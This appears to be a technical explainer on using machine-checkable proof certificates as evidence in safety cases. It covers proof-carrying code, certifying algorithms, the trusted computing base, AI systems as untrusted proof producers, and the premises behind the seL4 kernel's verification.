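# Machine-checkable certificates as evidence in AI safety cases

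## What a proof certificate is and what a safety case needs from it

A machine-checkable certificate is a proof, or the record of a computation, that a small computer program can check without trusting whoever produced it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Certificates come from logic and the theory of algorithms, while safety cases come from the regulation of nuclear plants and other dangerous machinery. The two overlap when someone offers a proof about software as part of the evidence that a machine will not hurt anyone, and they now overlap in artificial intelligence too. *Certificates in AI* (Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia, 2025) describes AI systems that deliver a checkable certificate with each result, and two leading developers have written safety cases into their safety policies.

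### A function that reads an array

The small function below, which picks one number out of five, is enough to introduce the vocabulary. It follows an example in the Viper Project's *Verifying programs with arrays*, a tutorial for Gobra, a tool that proves properties of Go code. The line beginning with "ensures" is an addition to that example.

```
// requires 0 <= i && i < len(a)
// ensures  res == a[i]
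func readArr(a [5]int, i int) (res int) {
    return a[i]
}
```

The two lines at the top are the specification, the formal statement of what the function must do. The first is a precondition, which requires the caller to supply an index i that is at least 0 and less than the length of the array. Go counts positions from 0, so the valid indices are 0 to 4. The second line specifies the result. Without these lines, the Go compiler accepts the function, even in a program that calls it with index −1 or 10 and crashes when run. Gobra reports an error before the program runs, because the index might be negative.

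From the code and the specification together, a verifier derives a proof obligation, a mathematical statement that must hold if the code is to meet its specification. Here it reads:

*For every array a of length 5 and every integer i, if 0 ≤ i < len(a), then the read at position i falls inside a, and the value returned equals a[i].*

The proof is one line long because the assumption already contains what the first half needs. Each caller must now prove that its index is in range. For a call with index 1, the caller must prove that 0 ≤ 1 < 5, which follows by arithmetic. A call with index 10 would require a proof that 10 < 5, which doesn't exist.

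In Lean, a programming language and theorem prover, a function can require a proof as an argument. The *Interlude* in Functional Programming in Lean includes a function that returns the third entry of a list. It takes the list and a proof that the list has more than two entries, and it cannot be called without that proof. According to Lean's documentation, an array read that takes this kind of proof performs no bounds check at run time. This saves time, but if something the proof relied on is false, no check will catch the error.

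"Proof" here means a formal proof, which Miller, in *Communicating and trusting proofs*, defines as a document with a precise syntax that a machine can check, though people may find it unreadable. The certificate is the document given to the proof checker, a program that accepts or rejects it. Miller wants the checker to be simple enough for people to inspect, and perhaps prove correct, so that nobody has to trust the much larger program that found the proof. Logicians say that a prover meets the de Bruijn criterion if a simple checker can check its output.

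Everything in the proof obligation is mathematics. To carry its conclusion over to a program that runs, one needs premises, things that the proof takes as true without proving them. For the array function they include at least these:

- The integers in the proof behave like the integers in the processor.
- The length that the program records for an array matches the memory that the array occupies.
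- The compiler produces machine code that does what the source code does.
- The operating system, processor and memory run that machine code faithfully.
- The logic is consistent, and the proof checker implements it correctly.

The trusted computing base is everything that must be correct but is not proved correct for the certificate's conclusion to hold for the running system. Its size depends on the conclusion one wants. The guide *Trust* reproduces Mario Carneiro's list of what one has to trust when using Lean. Someone who wants only the theorem about a program relies on the logic, the checker and the computer that runs the checker. If the theorem must also hold for the compiled program, they rely on Lean's compiler, the C compiler it uses, and any hand-written code that replaces a Lean function as well. The list also includes physical sources of error, such as cosmic rays and magnets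 on the hard drive.

Such premises do fail in practice. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) describes a binary search that Jon Bentley had proved correct in a well-known textbook, but that could read outside its array. The program finds the midpoint of a range by adding the two ends and halving the sum, which is always correct if integers are unbounded. On a machine whose largest integer is 2³¹ − 1, the sum of two large indices can wrap round to a negative number, so the midpoint is negative and the read goes out of bounds. This happens only with arrays of about a billion entries or more, so the error sat in Java's standard library for about nine years before it broke anyone's program. A proof checker would not have caught the error if the formal proof had also treated integers as unbounded.

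The compiler can also be the weak point. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits describes a Lean function for extracting part of a string whose compiled code did not match its logical definition. When asked for one byte at an extremely distant position, the definition gave the empty string, while the compiled code returned the whole string. A proof that used both answers could derive a contradiction, and from that any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof relied on native evaluation, a shortcut in which compiled code does a calculation and Lean's core checker accepts the answer as an axiom, so the core checker was not at fault. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, and that list included the extra one. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records the repair of a separate bug, this time in the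 core checker, that let a malicious program running in the same process get a proof of any statement accepted.

The checker also cannot determine whether the specification is the right one. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, but "not whether it is the intended statement". Miller imagines a company that posts a theorem on a marketplace and pays whoever proves it. The company can ignore who sells the proof, but it must make sure that the theorem it posted is the one it needs.

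### Certificates for answers, for programs, and from authorities

The proof about the array function covers all inputs at once. A weaker kind of certificate, which often takes less effort, covers a single answer. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) defines a certifying algorithm as one that takes an input x and returns an output y and a witness w. A separate checker accepts the triple (x, y, w) only if w proves that y is correct for x.

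For example, suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, and supplies the integers −1 and 3 as a witness. The checker confirms that −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6 and that 6 divides both numbers. These checks are enough because any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide −1 × 84 + 3 × 30, which is 6, so no common divisor can be larger. The user does not have to know how the program found −1 and 3, or why such a pair always exists.

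Mehlhorn and his colleague Näher got the idea from a bug in LEDA, their software library. LEDA included a test for whether a graph is planar, meaning it can be drawn on paper with no edges crossing. The test implemented a published algorithm that had been proved correct. In 1993 a researcher sent them a planar drawing of a graph that the program had declared non-planar. The implementation was wrong, and users had accepted its unexplained "no" partly because they knew the algorithm was right. The later version justifies a "no" by identifying a part of the graph that has one of two shapes that no planar graph can contain, which a short program can verify.

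The difference affects what belongs in the trusted computing base. A witness accompanies the answer the machine produced, so a compiler error or a faulty chip on the producer's side will normally show up as a rejected witness. Users need to trust only the checker and whatever it runs on. McConnell and colleagues point out that verifying a program, strictly speaking, requires verifying the hardware, operating system and compiler beneath it. But a witness covers only one case, and when the checker rejects it, the user has no answer. That may be tolerable in a mathematics library, but it may not be in a controller that must act within milliseconds, where a proof for all inputs, finished before deployment, has the advantage.

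"Certificate" can also mean a signed document in which an authority records a decision, for instance that a type of aircraft may carry passengers. No program can check whether such a document is true. It depends on the judgement of an assessor, meaning the auditor, certifier or regulator who decides whether the evidence is good enough. That evidence may include a proof certificate.

### Safety cases

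In many industries, assessors read a safety case. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the British Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), treats a safety case as one form of assurance case, which is a reasoned argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system will operate as intended "for a defined application in a defined environment". In a safety case, the claim is that the system is acceptably safe in a given context. Security cases are another form of assurance case.

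Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, divides an assurance case into a claim, the evidence, and a structured argument that the evidence suffices for the claim. The argument is the new part, because an older kind of standard lists only the evidence that a developer must produce. For example, DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, has 71 objectives for the most critical software but no explicit account of why meeting them makes the software fit to fly. The writer of an assurance case has to supply that account, deriving a local claim at each step from evidence or from lower claims.

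Engineers usually draw the argument as a diagram, in one of two notations:

- **Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)** comes from the consultancy Adelard. A claim is a statement that an assessor can judge true or false. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* gives "Unit testing is complete" as an example.
- **Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)** comes from the University of York. Claims appear as goals, a strategy explains how lower goals support a higher one, and a solution points to a piece of evidence, such as a hardware reliability report. Context nodes define terms and operating conditions. An assumption node holds a proposition that, as Adelard explains, has no support within the argument.

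Rushby finds CAE and GSN much alike, but CAE puts more weight on justifying each step and GSN on the argument's overall structure. He also complains that neither has fully defined semantics, so two readers may interpret an assumption or a context node differently.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says safety cases entered formal use in the British nuclear industry in 1965. They have since spread to car manufacturing, healthcare, high-rise buildings and other fields. They moved to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, in 2024, when papers by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues proposed them, both citing their record in older industries. The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda in the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety frameworks.

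Feakins and colleagues think that AI safety cases have lost much of what safety cases offered in older industries. There, a safety case begins with the design and lasts until the system is decommissioned, so an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions taken throughout its development. They object that AI safety cases mostly justify releasing a finished model on the ground that tests found nothing bad. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the difficulty to the AI systems themselves. Classical safety cases presuppose a precise specification, stable components and known ways of failing, whereas developers discover what a large model can do after they have trained it, and a supplier may change the model without the system owner's knowledge. Lee and colleagues still list formal methods among their seven families of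 evidence. But a proof has to show that a system meets a specification, and nobody has written one for most of what people want from a language model.

### From the formal object to the physical system

Even with a perfect specification, there is a gap between what a certificate proves and what a safety case must show, and this gap is not specific to AI. *Functional Programming in Lean* distinguishes mathematical propositions, which depend only on definitions, from facts about the world, such as whether penguins fly. Theorem provers deal only with mathematical propositions, so a certificate shows that a formal object, such as a program text or a table of network weights, satisfies a formal statement. A safety case concerns a physical system in a setting that includes people. Rushby makes a corresponding distinction between deductive steps, where the conclusion must be true if the premises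 are, and inductive steps, which strongly support a conclusion without proving it. Every step in a certificate is deductive, but the safety case that uses it is inductive as a whole.

Suppose the array function runs in an infusion pump. The array holds the highest permitted dose for each of five classes of patient, and i is the class that a nurse picks on the screen. A certificate establishes that every read stays inside the array and returns entry i. The system-level claim is that the pump, as nurses use it on these wards, will not deliver a dangerous dose. This claim can be false even when the certificate is valid. If the screen lists adults first but the array lists infants first, an infant gets an adult's limit, even though every index is in range and every proof obligation holds. One of the five limits could also be medically wrong, or the motor could pump more than the software commands.

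In a GSN diagram of the pump, the certificate would be the solution under one low-level goal, "no read outside the dose table". An engineer needs to enter the premises separately, either as unsupported assumptions or as goals with their own evidence, such as compiler tests, hardware failure data, and a pharmacist's review of the five numbers. So along with the certificate, an assessor needs the exact statement proved, the exact version of the code it concerns, and the list of premises, though judging how much confidence each step deserves is harder.

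A real array failed in a similar way in April 2026. Ten AI agents had written a version of the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for any input under a gigabyte. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an experiment in which another AI agent attacked the code with fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of malformed inputs. More than 105 million runs produced no memory fault in the application code, a strong result for a kind of software with a long history of them. But the agent did find one in Lean's runtime, the support code beneath every compiled Lean program. To make an array of n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes, and for n = 2⁶⁴ − 1 that sum wraps round to 23. The program then tried to read up to n bytes into a space of 23. The theorem was still true, but the premise that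 an array's recorded length matches its memory was false for every Lean program that made such a request. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026) records the repair. The agent also found that a 156-byte file could crash the part of the library that opens ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about.

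## Proof-carrying code and the checking of untrusted proofs

Proof-carrying code is a scheme for two parties who have no reason to trust each other. A code producer wants to run a program on someone else's machine, and a code consumer, who controls the machine, has to decide whether to allow it. Necula and Lee (1996) tried the scheme on operating-system kernels in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*. A kernel controls the computer's memory and devices, so one bad write inside it can bring down everything else. Application developers still want to put code there because it runs faster. The standard example is a packet filter, a small routine that examines each packet arriving from the network and selects the ones an application needs.

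Before proof-carrying code, a kernel could guard against an unsafe packet filter by interpreting it and checking every step, or by inserting a test before each memory access. Both methods slow the handling of every packet. The kernel could also require a digital signature, which adds no delay once it has been checked but only establishes where the code came from. With proof-carrying code, the producer proves in advance that the tests would always succeed, so the kernel leaves them out.

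### From instruction to condition to proof

The exchange has five steps:

1. The consumer publishes a safety policy, which is the specification in this scheme. It contains a precondition (what the consumer guarantees whenever it calls the code), a set of proof rules, and a verification-condition generator, a program that reads machine code and writes out the formula the producer must prove.
2. The producer compiles the program, adds annotations that describe its loops, runs the generator and proves the resulting formula, the verification condition. Code, annotations and proof travel together.
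3. The consumer runs its own copy of the generator on the code it has received.
4. The consumer's proof checker confirms that the proof establishes this formula under the published rules.
5. The consumer runs the code as often as it likes, with no further checks.

Because of the third step, the consumer never relies on the producer's claim about what the proof proves. If someone alters the code in transit, the formula will usually change and the old proof will no longer prove it. If the altered package still passes the check, the altered code is also safe.

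For packet filters, the precondition says that register r1 holds the address of the packet and register r2 its length in bytes, which is at least 64, the minimum for Ethernet. It also says which addresses the filter may read:

*For every i, if 0 ≤ i < r2 and i is a multiple of 8, then the address r1 + i is readable.*

Suppose a filter needs to know what kind of packet has arrived. Ethernet records this in bytes 12 and 13. The load instruction on the DEC Alpha processor fetches eight bytes at a time, from addresses divisible by 8, so the filter fetches the block that starts at byte 8:

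```
LDQ r0, 8(r1)   ; load the 8 bytes at address r1 + 8 into r0
RET             ; return
```

The generator works backwards from the end. The return instruction adds nothing, because this policy demands nothing of the final result. For a load, the generator's rule is that the address must be readable, and that whatever the later instructions require must hold once the loaded value is in the register. The verification condition is therefore:

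*For all register values and memory contents, if the precondition holds, then r1 + 8 is readable.*

The proof takes i = 8 in the precondition. This works because 8 is nonnegative, a multiple of 8, and less than r2, which is at least 64.

A load at offset 64 could not be proved safe, because it needs 64 < r2 and the precondition guarantees only that r2 is at least 64. The producer can repair the filter by adding a branch that skips the load unless the packet length exceeds 64. The generator turns a branch into an implication, so the new condition requires a readable address only when 64 < r2, which can be proved. The rules treat addition as the processor's 64-bit operation, which can wrap around, so they avoid the mistake of ignoring overflow that invalidated the textbook proof of binary search.

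The full policy lets a filter read only the packet and a small scratch area, and write only to the scratch area. It also protects certain registers and allows only forward jumps, so every filter finishes. It doesn't require the filter to do anything useful, so a filter that rejects every packet satisfies it.

### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in Alpha assembly language and generated a proof for each. Their prover took 5 to 10 seconds per filter when it ran without help.

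| Filter accepts | Instructions | Code and proof (bytes) | Checking time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

Necula and Lee tested their proof-carrying packet filters on 200,000 packets recorded from a busy network at Carnegie Mellon University. The filters were faster than every alternative they tried. The BSD Packet Filter, the interpreter in common use, was about ten times slower. Filters with inserted memory tests, a method called software fault isolation, were about 25 per cent slower, and filters in the safe part of the language Modula-3 were also slower. The proofs were about three times as large as the code.

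The proof is checked only once, and the faster code then saves time on every packet. For the fourth filter, these savings made up for the checking time after 1,200 packets compared with the interpreter, 10,500 compared with Modula-3 and 28,000 compared with software fault isolation. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so this took less than half a minute in every comparison.

These were tiny programs without loops, though. A loop needs an invariant, a statement that holds on every pass, and the prover could not find invariants. Necula and Lee also certified a 39-instruction checksum routine that contains a loop, but they had to write the invariant by hand. The routine ran twice as fast as the version in the kernel, and its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check.

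### Touchstone, a compiler that justifies its output

Few programmers would write invariants for machine code, but a compiler can do it for them because it already has a good deal of information about the program. Necula and Lee built Touchstone, a compiler that translates a type-safe subset of C into optimised Alpha code and produces a proof that the result is type-safe and memory-safe (*The Design and Implementation of a Certifying Compiler*, 1998).

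The alternative would have been to prove the compiler correct, as the developers of CompCert later did. Such a proof has to cover every program the compiler might be given and every optimisation it might apply, and a small change to the compiler can mean redoing the proof. A proof about one output covers only that program and doesn't need to describe how the optimiser works. McConnell and colleagues' certifying algorithms likewise provide evidence for each output instead of relying on a proof of the whole algorithm.

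For a loop that adds up the elements of an array, a conservative compiler tests the index before each read. The Touchstone compiler removes this test because the index i starts at 0 and only increases, and the loop stops when i reaches the array's length. It passes on the invariant i ≥ 0 as an annotation. The policy allows a read at position i of an array of length n if 0 ≤ i and i < n. The annotation supplies the first condition, and the loop's stopping test supplies the second. A false annotation would be rejected, because the verification condition also requires a proof that the invariant holds when the loop starts and that each pass preserves it. The prover needs no human help here because it only has to re-derive the reasoning the compiler used to remove the test.

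On eight benchmark programs, the proofs averaged 2.5 times the size of the machine code. Proving took 22 per cent of the total time, while generating the conditions and checking the proofs took about 3 per cent each. The compiled programs ran about 10 per cent faster than those from the GNU compiler and about 12 per cent slower than those from DEC's compiler. Touchstone had to leave some array-bounds checks in two of the eight programs because array positions depended on the contents of other tables.

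During development, the checks exposed many compiler bugs and missed only one. They could miss it because the proof shows only that the output is safe, not that it matches the source program's behavior. If Touchstone had compiled the sum into a product, the checker would still have accepted the proof.

### What the consumer still has to trust

Necula and Lee stressed how little the code consumer has to trust. Their first proof checker was about five pages of C, and anyone who distrusted it could write their own. But the consumer also relies on other components, and an error in any of them can let unsafe code through.

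| Part | Who supplies it | Effect of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Code, annotations, proof | Producer | The consumer rejects the package, or the code is safe anyway |
| Precondition | Consumer | The proof relies on something false about how the consumer calls the code |
| Condition generator | Consumer | Both sides work on the wrong formula |
| Proof rules | Consumer | An unsafe program may have a valid proof |
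| Proof checker | Consumer | A bad proof may pass |

These parts grew when Cedilla Systems, a company in Pittsburgh, built a version of the method for Java programs. Colby, Lee and Necula (2000) demonstrated it in *A Proof-Carrying Code Architecture for Java*. Its proofs had shrunk to between 10 and 40 per cent of the size of the code. However, Appel (2001) reported in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* that its condition generator ran to 23,000 lines of C, and he thought a machine-checked proof of such a program "would be a daunting task". The policy needed about 150 proof rules for Java's type system, according to Necula's textbook chapter *Proof-Carrying Code*. People had proved such rules sound on paper, often for a simplified version of the system.

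*Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses* (Wu, Appel and Stump, 2003) reports that League, Shao and Trifonov had shown a typing rule in SpecialJ, the Cedilla system, to be unsound. A more careful producer would not have fixed this, and even a flawless proof checker can accept an unsafe program if a rule is unsound, because each step of the proof follows the published rules.

### Appel's foundational version

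Appel removed the condition generator and proved the typing rules as theorems instead of assuming them as axioms. The consumer states, in ordinary higher-order logic, what each processor instruction does to the registers and memory. In this description, a load from a forbidden address has no next state. A program is safe if every state it can reach has a next state. The producer must prove this about the machine code, represented as a list of numbers.

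Types still help the producer find a proof, but the consumer no longer has to trust the typing rules. Necula's system, for example, assumed as an axiom that if v points to a pair of values, then addresses v and v + 1 are readable. *A Semantic Model of Types and Machine Instructions for Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel and Felty, 1999) defines "points to a pair" to include readability, so the rule becomes a short theorem. An unsound rule would have no proof. Producers can also use their own type systems, so the consumer isn't tied to one programming language.

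Wu and colleagues give line counts for the trusted parts of both designs:

| Trusted part | Cedilla, for Java | Princeton prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Condition generator | 23,000 | None |
| Proof checker and proof-search interpreter | 2,200 | 803 |
| Typing rules | 700 | None |
| Logic and arithmetic | No separate count | 295 |
| Description of the processor | Inside the generator | 1,465 |
| Definition of safety | Inside the generator | 105 |
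| Total | About 26,000 | 2,668 |

The two systems served different languages and processors, so the tenfold difference is only a rough guide. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) cites a study of early Java-enabled browsers that found about one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, the larger base would contain eight or nine such bugs and the smaller one about one.

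In the first prototype, proofs could be 1,000 times as large as the program. Wu and colleagues reduced this by having the producer send, once, a type checker written as a simple logic program and a proof that each of its rules is sound. After that, each program needs only a hint that guides the type checker through it. This added 366 lines to the trusted base. The supporting theory was about 100,000 lines, none of which the consumer had to trust. Checking a program of 1,816 instructions took 2.2 seconds.

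Most of what remained in the trusted base was specification. Appel and colleagues count 2,668 lines, of which 1,865 make up the logic, the description of the processor and the definition of safety. "An accurate checker does no good if it checks the wrong theorem," they write. An adversary may supply only the proof, because one who can choose the axioms can make them inconsistent and prove anything, and one who can choose the theorem can pick a vacuous one.

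### What became of the idea

Princeton University's *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, a retrospective on the project, dates it from 1999 to 2005, when all its components were in place. It credits the project with techniques that later program-proof tools adopted. It lists theses and papers, but no product that shipped with the technology and no certifier who relied on it. Cedilla's paper announced a plan to release its system to the public, and also mentions no certifier. Necula and Lee cite a 1997 system by Cimatti and colleagues meant for certifying safety-critical software. It checked each compilation for full equivalence with the source, a stronger property than Touchstone's, but only for a simple language without loops or function calls. It is unclear whether a certification authority ever gave that system any weight, so an assessor can learn from the design of proof-carrying code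 but has no precedent to cite for its use.

Weaker forms of proof-carrying code did reach users. Necula places Java's bytecode verifier at one end of the proof-carrying code spectrum, because it relies on type declarations that come with the untrusted code. Sun's KVM, a version of Java for small devices, also required the code to carry loop invariants, which made verification simpler and faster.

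Linux now accepts kernel extensions much larger than packet filters through a mechanism called eBPF. The producer sends no proof. Instead, a verifier in the kernel analyses each program. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Rex* that the verifier rejects some safe programs, which programmers must then rework. The verifier also grew from about 7,300 lines in 2019 to about 17,900 in 2023. Having the consumer do all the reasoning spares producers from writing proofs, but the consumer must again trust a large program.

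### AI systems as untrusted producers

The main obstacle in the 1990s was producing the proofs, and AI systems have changed that. In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve (The New York Times, *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*, 2026). The refutation came with a machine-checked Lean proof, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, October 2026).

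The roles are the same as in the packet filter case. The AI system is the untrusted producer, the Lean statement of the theorem serves as the safety policy, and Lean's core checker decides whether the proof is valid, though the checker itself occasionally has faults. Readers still need to confirm that the statement defines 3-SAT and running time in the usual way. This is fairly easy for a famous conjecture, because thousands of people know how it should be stated and have no stake in the producer's success. A theorem about a company's own product may have no readers who are both knowledgeable and independent.

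*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI systems used for ordinary decisions produce "proof-carrying output", meaning that each answer comes with a machine-checkable proof that it complies with a published rule. A named authority publishes the rule as a formula φ that a computer can evaluate, and an input x and output y comply if φ(x, y) = 1. Whoever intends to act on the answer first has independent programs check the proof, then records a cryptographic commitment to the question, rule, answer, proof, checker version and time in a ledger that nobody can rewrite. The proof stays private until an audit.

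Avni and colleagues built working examples for tax computation, autonomous vehicles and recommendation systems. In the tax case, a proof can show that the amount due follows from the declared income under the published rules, but not that the taxpayer declared all their income or that the formula captures the tax law correctly. Avni and colleagues place both problems outside their scope, along with free-form prose, which is most of what language models produce. Unlike the 1996 scheme, the ledger lets an auditor establish afterwards which rule and checker were used, and that the check came before the action.

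Avni and colleagues also have the right party set the policy. In every version of the scheme, the side that bears the risk defines "safe", and the side that wants approval supplies the proof. Necula and Lee considered letting a producer propose a new policy, but only if the consumer could first establish that it implied some basic notion of safety. If the maker of the infusion pump wrote its own theorem, it could cover only the reads from the dose table and not the doses.

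An operating system could easily control the safety policy because memory safety means the same thing for every program. Experts could write one policy and apply it to any number of producers, and Princeton's definition of safety took 105 lines. A specification of what a product should do differs for each product, and the people best able to write it usually work for the producer. An assessor can still control the policy by agreeing on the exact statement to be proved, its definitions and its preconditions before the proof begins, and by having someone independent of the producer read them.

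## The seL4 kernel and the list of what a proof assumes

seL4 is an operating-system kernel whose developers have proved that its C code meets a full specification of its behaviour. The safety policy for packet filters only kept untrusted code from doing harm, whereas the seL4 specification covers the result of every request that a program can make of the kernel. The developers also publish their premises as a single list, so anyone who wants to rely on the kernel can see what still needs checking.

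In the overview *seL4*, Heiser (2026) notes that mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. The seL4 kernel has 10,000 to 12,000. It is a microkernel, so device drivers, file systems and networking run outside it as ordinary programs. Its main job is to keep programs apart and let them communicate only where the system's designer allows it. It does this with capabilities, which are tokens that each give the holder certain rights to one object, such as a page of memory. A program without a capability for a page can't read it.

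### From security properties to machine code

The chain of proofs connects five descriptions of the kernel:

- The security properties say that the kernel stops a program from changing data without authorisation (integrity), from interfering with other programs' resources (availability) and from learning information without authorisation (confidentiality).
- The abstract specification says what each kernel operation does. Its scheduler, for example, may pick any thread that is ready to run.
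- The executable specification says how. Its scheduler searches a set of queues, starting with the highest priority.
- The C code stores those queues as linked lists.
- The binary is the machine code that the GCC compiler produces from the C code.

Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *seL4*, the paper on the original proof, linked the C code to the executable specification, and the executable specification to the abstract one. Both links are refinement proofs, which show that the more concrete machine never does anything the more abstract one forbids. For each link they defined a relation R between concrete states s and abstract states σ, and proved this for every step the machine can take:

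*If R relates s to σ, and the concrete machine can go from s to s′, then the abstract machine can go from σ to some σ′ such that R relates s′ to σ′.*

The condition holds when the C code takes a thread from the highest-priority queue, because that thread is ready to run and the abstract scheduler could have picked it too. In the model, user programs can change any memory they can reach, in any way, between kernel operations. The theorem therefore covers programs written to attack the kernel.

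On the upper link, 80 per cent of the effort went into the invariants, which are facts that every kernel operation must preserve, such as that no two kernel objects overlap in memory.

Refinement doesn't guarantee that every security property of the specification also holds for the code. A specification that lets the scheduler pick any ready thread also allows a scheduler whose choice depends on a secret, so the C code could leak the secret and still refine the specification. Confidentiality therefore needed a separate proof, which the developers finished later.

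A separate set of tools covers the step from C to binary by proving that the compiled kernel behaves the same way as the C code. Like Touchstone, these tools justify one output at a time, but they prove that the output matches its source, not only that it is safe, so the trusted computing base does not include GCC. They rely partly on two automatic solvers, Z3 and SONOLAR, which the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* rates as less trustworthy than Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant used for the rest of the chain.

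The original proof took about 20 person-years, 9 of which went into tools and libraries. Writing the specifications and the kernel took about 2.5 person-years. The proof that the C code refined the executable specification exposed 160 bugs. Testing, static analysis and early use had found only 16 of them. The original proof was 200,000 lines long, and Heiser puts the present total at well over a million.

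A change to the code breaks the proof until someone repairs it, and the effort required doesn't depend only on the size of the change. Klein and colleagues added a system call that bundled several existing ones, which took a day to write and less than a person-week to re-prove. Adding a faster form of message reply changed less than 5 per cent of the code, but re-proving took about a person-year because the change violated invariants that much of the proof relied on. So an assessor shouldn't accept the published proofs as evidence for a kernel that a supplier has modified, even if the supplier describes the changes as light.

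### Which versions have which proofs

Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean* that "I have downloaded seL4" does not imply "I have a verified kernel". The source code supports many processors and options, and the proofs cover only some combinations. The table below follows the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, updated with results from Proofcraft (2026), a company that develops the proofs.

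| Configuration | C code meets specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary matches C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, Sabre Lite board | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Yes | No | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes (August 2026) | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sources differ |
| 64-bit RISC-V with real-time extensions | Yes (June 2026) | No | No | No |
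| 64-bit x86 | Yes | No | No | No |

The real-time extensions let a designer cap the processor time each task may use, which matters when a critical control loop shares a chip with less critical software. Public sources are inconsistent about the binary proof for ordinary 64-bit RISC-V. Heiser announced it in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (2021), and Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* still lists it, but the Foundation's list of configurations doesn't. Someone relying on that proof should ask which version of the kernel it covers and whether the tools still succeed on the current one.

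All these proofs are for a kernel that runs on a single core. A project to verify a design with a separate copy of the kernel on each core should finish in the third quarter of 2028, according to the seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap*. A product that runs one seL4 kernel across several cores uses an unverified version, in which developers have found defects.

### The premises and who has to check them

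The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that no functional defect has been found in verified code since the first proof in 2009. Over the same period, even in verified configurations, the developers found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code, and in the assumptions about hardware and compilers. An assessor's time is therefore better spent checking the proof's assumptions than the verified C code.

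On Arm, about 340 lines of assembly code handle kernel entry, kernel exit and some direct hardware access. On exit, this code restores the registers of the program that runs next. If it restored one wrongly, the program would resume with a wrong value, possibly another program's data, even though every theorem about the C code was still true. The kernel's developers review these lines by hand, and anyone who adapts them to a new chip has to repeat the review.

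The boot code, about 1,200 lines, has to establish the invariants that the refinement proof relies on. The proof shows that each operation preserves the invariants if they already hold, but nobody has proved that the current boot code makes them hold. If it created two overlapping objects, the kernel would start in a state that the theorem doesn't cover. The kernel's developers have to check this code, and whoever supplies the boot loader has to check that it hands over the machine in the state the kernel requires. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Daniel Schwyn of the company Neutrality describes a mismatch on x86, where the kernel requires the processor to be in an older 32-bit mode but the firmware of modern servers leaves it in 64-bit mode.

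The proof assumes that the kernel's code for managing the cache and the translation lookaside buffer (TLB) works and has no effect on the kernel's own data. This is a premise because the model leaves out both of these kinds of fast storage inside the processor. The cache holds copies of recently used memory, and the TLB holds recent translations from the addresses programs use to physical addresses. If the kernel takes a page away from program A and gives it to program B, it must also remove the old translation, or A can go on reading a page that now contains B's data. A missing removal, or a fault in the chip's instruction for it, would break the isolation between A and B. The kernel's developers have to review and test how the kernel uses these operations, and the system's builder has to check the chosen chip against its manufacturer's list of known faults.

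Virtual memory is harder to classify. The developers have verified the code that uses address translation to separate programs. However, the kernel also reaches its own data through translated addresses, and if it changed those translations by mistake, its variables would in effect move while it was using them. The proof assumes that kernel memory is flat and stable. To justify this, the developers worked out which conditions keep it stable and proved that the kernel meets them. But Isabelle could not check that the list of conditions was complete, so "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions", as the Foundation puts it. A missed condition would invalidate the assumption, and probably only an expert on both the processor and the proof would notice it.

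The assumption about direct memory access (DMA) is the one that a system builder can most easily violate. A network card with DMA writes incoming packets into memory without going through the processor and its address translation. The driver, an ordinary program, tells the card where to write. If the driver gives an address inside the kernel, the next packet overwrites kernel memory, even if the driver has no capability for that memory. The Foundation says that the proof holds for a system with such devices only if their drivers are formally verified.

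The usual hardware defence is an IOMMU, a unit that restricts which memory a device can reach. Heiser describes systems that run an unmodified Linux driver in a virtual machine and use an IOMMU to contain its device. None of the verified configurations includes the IOMMU, so a safety case needs separate evidence that the software sets it up correctly.

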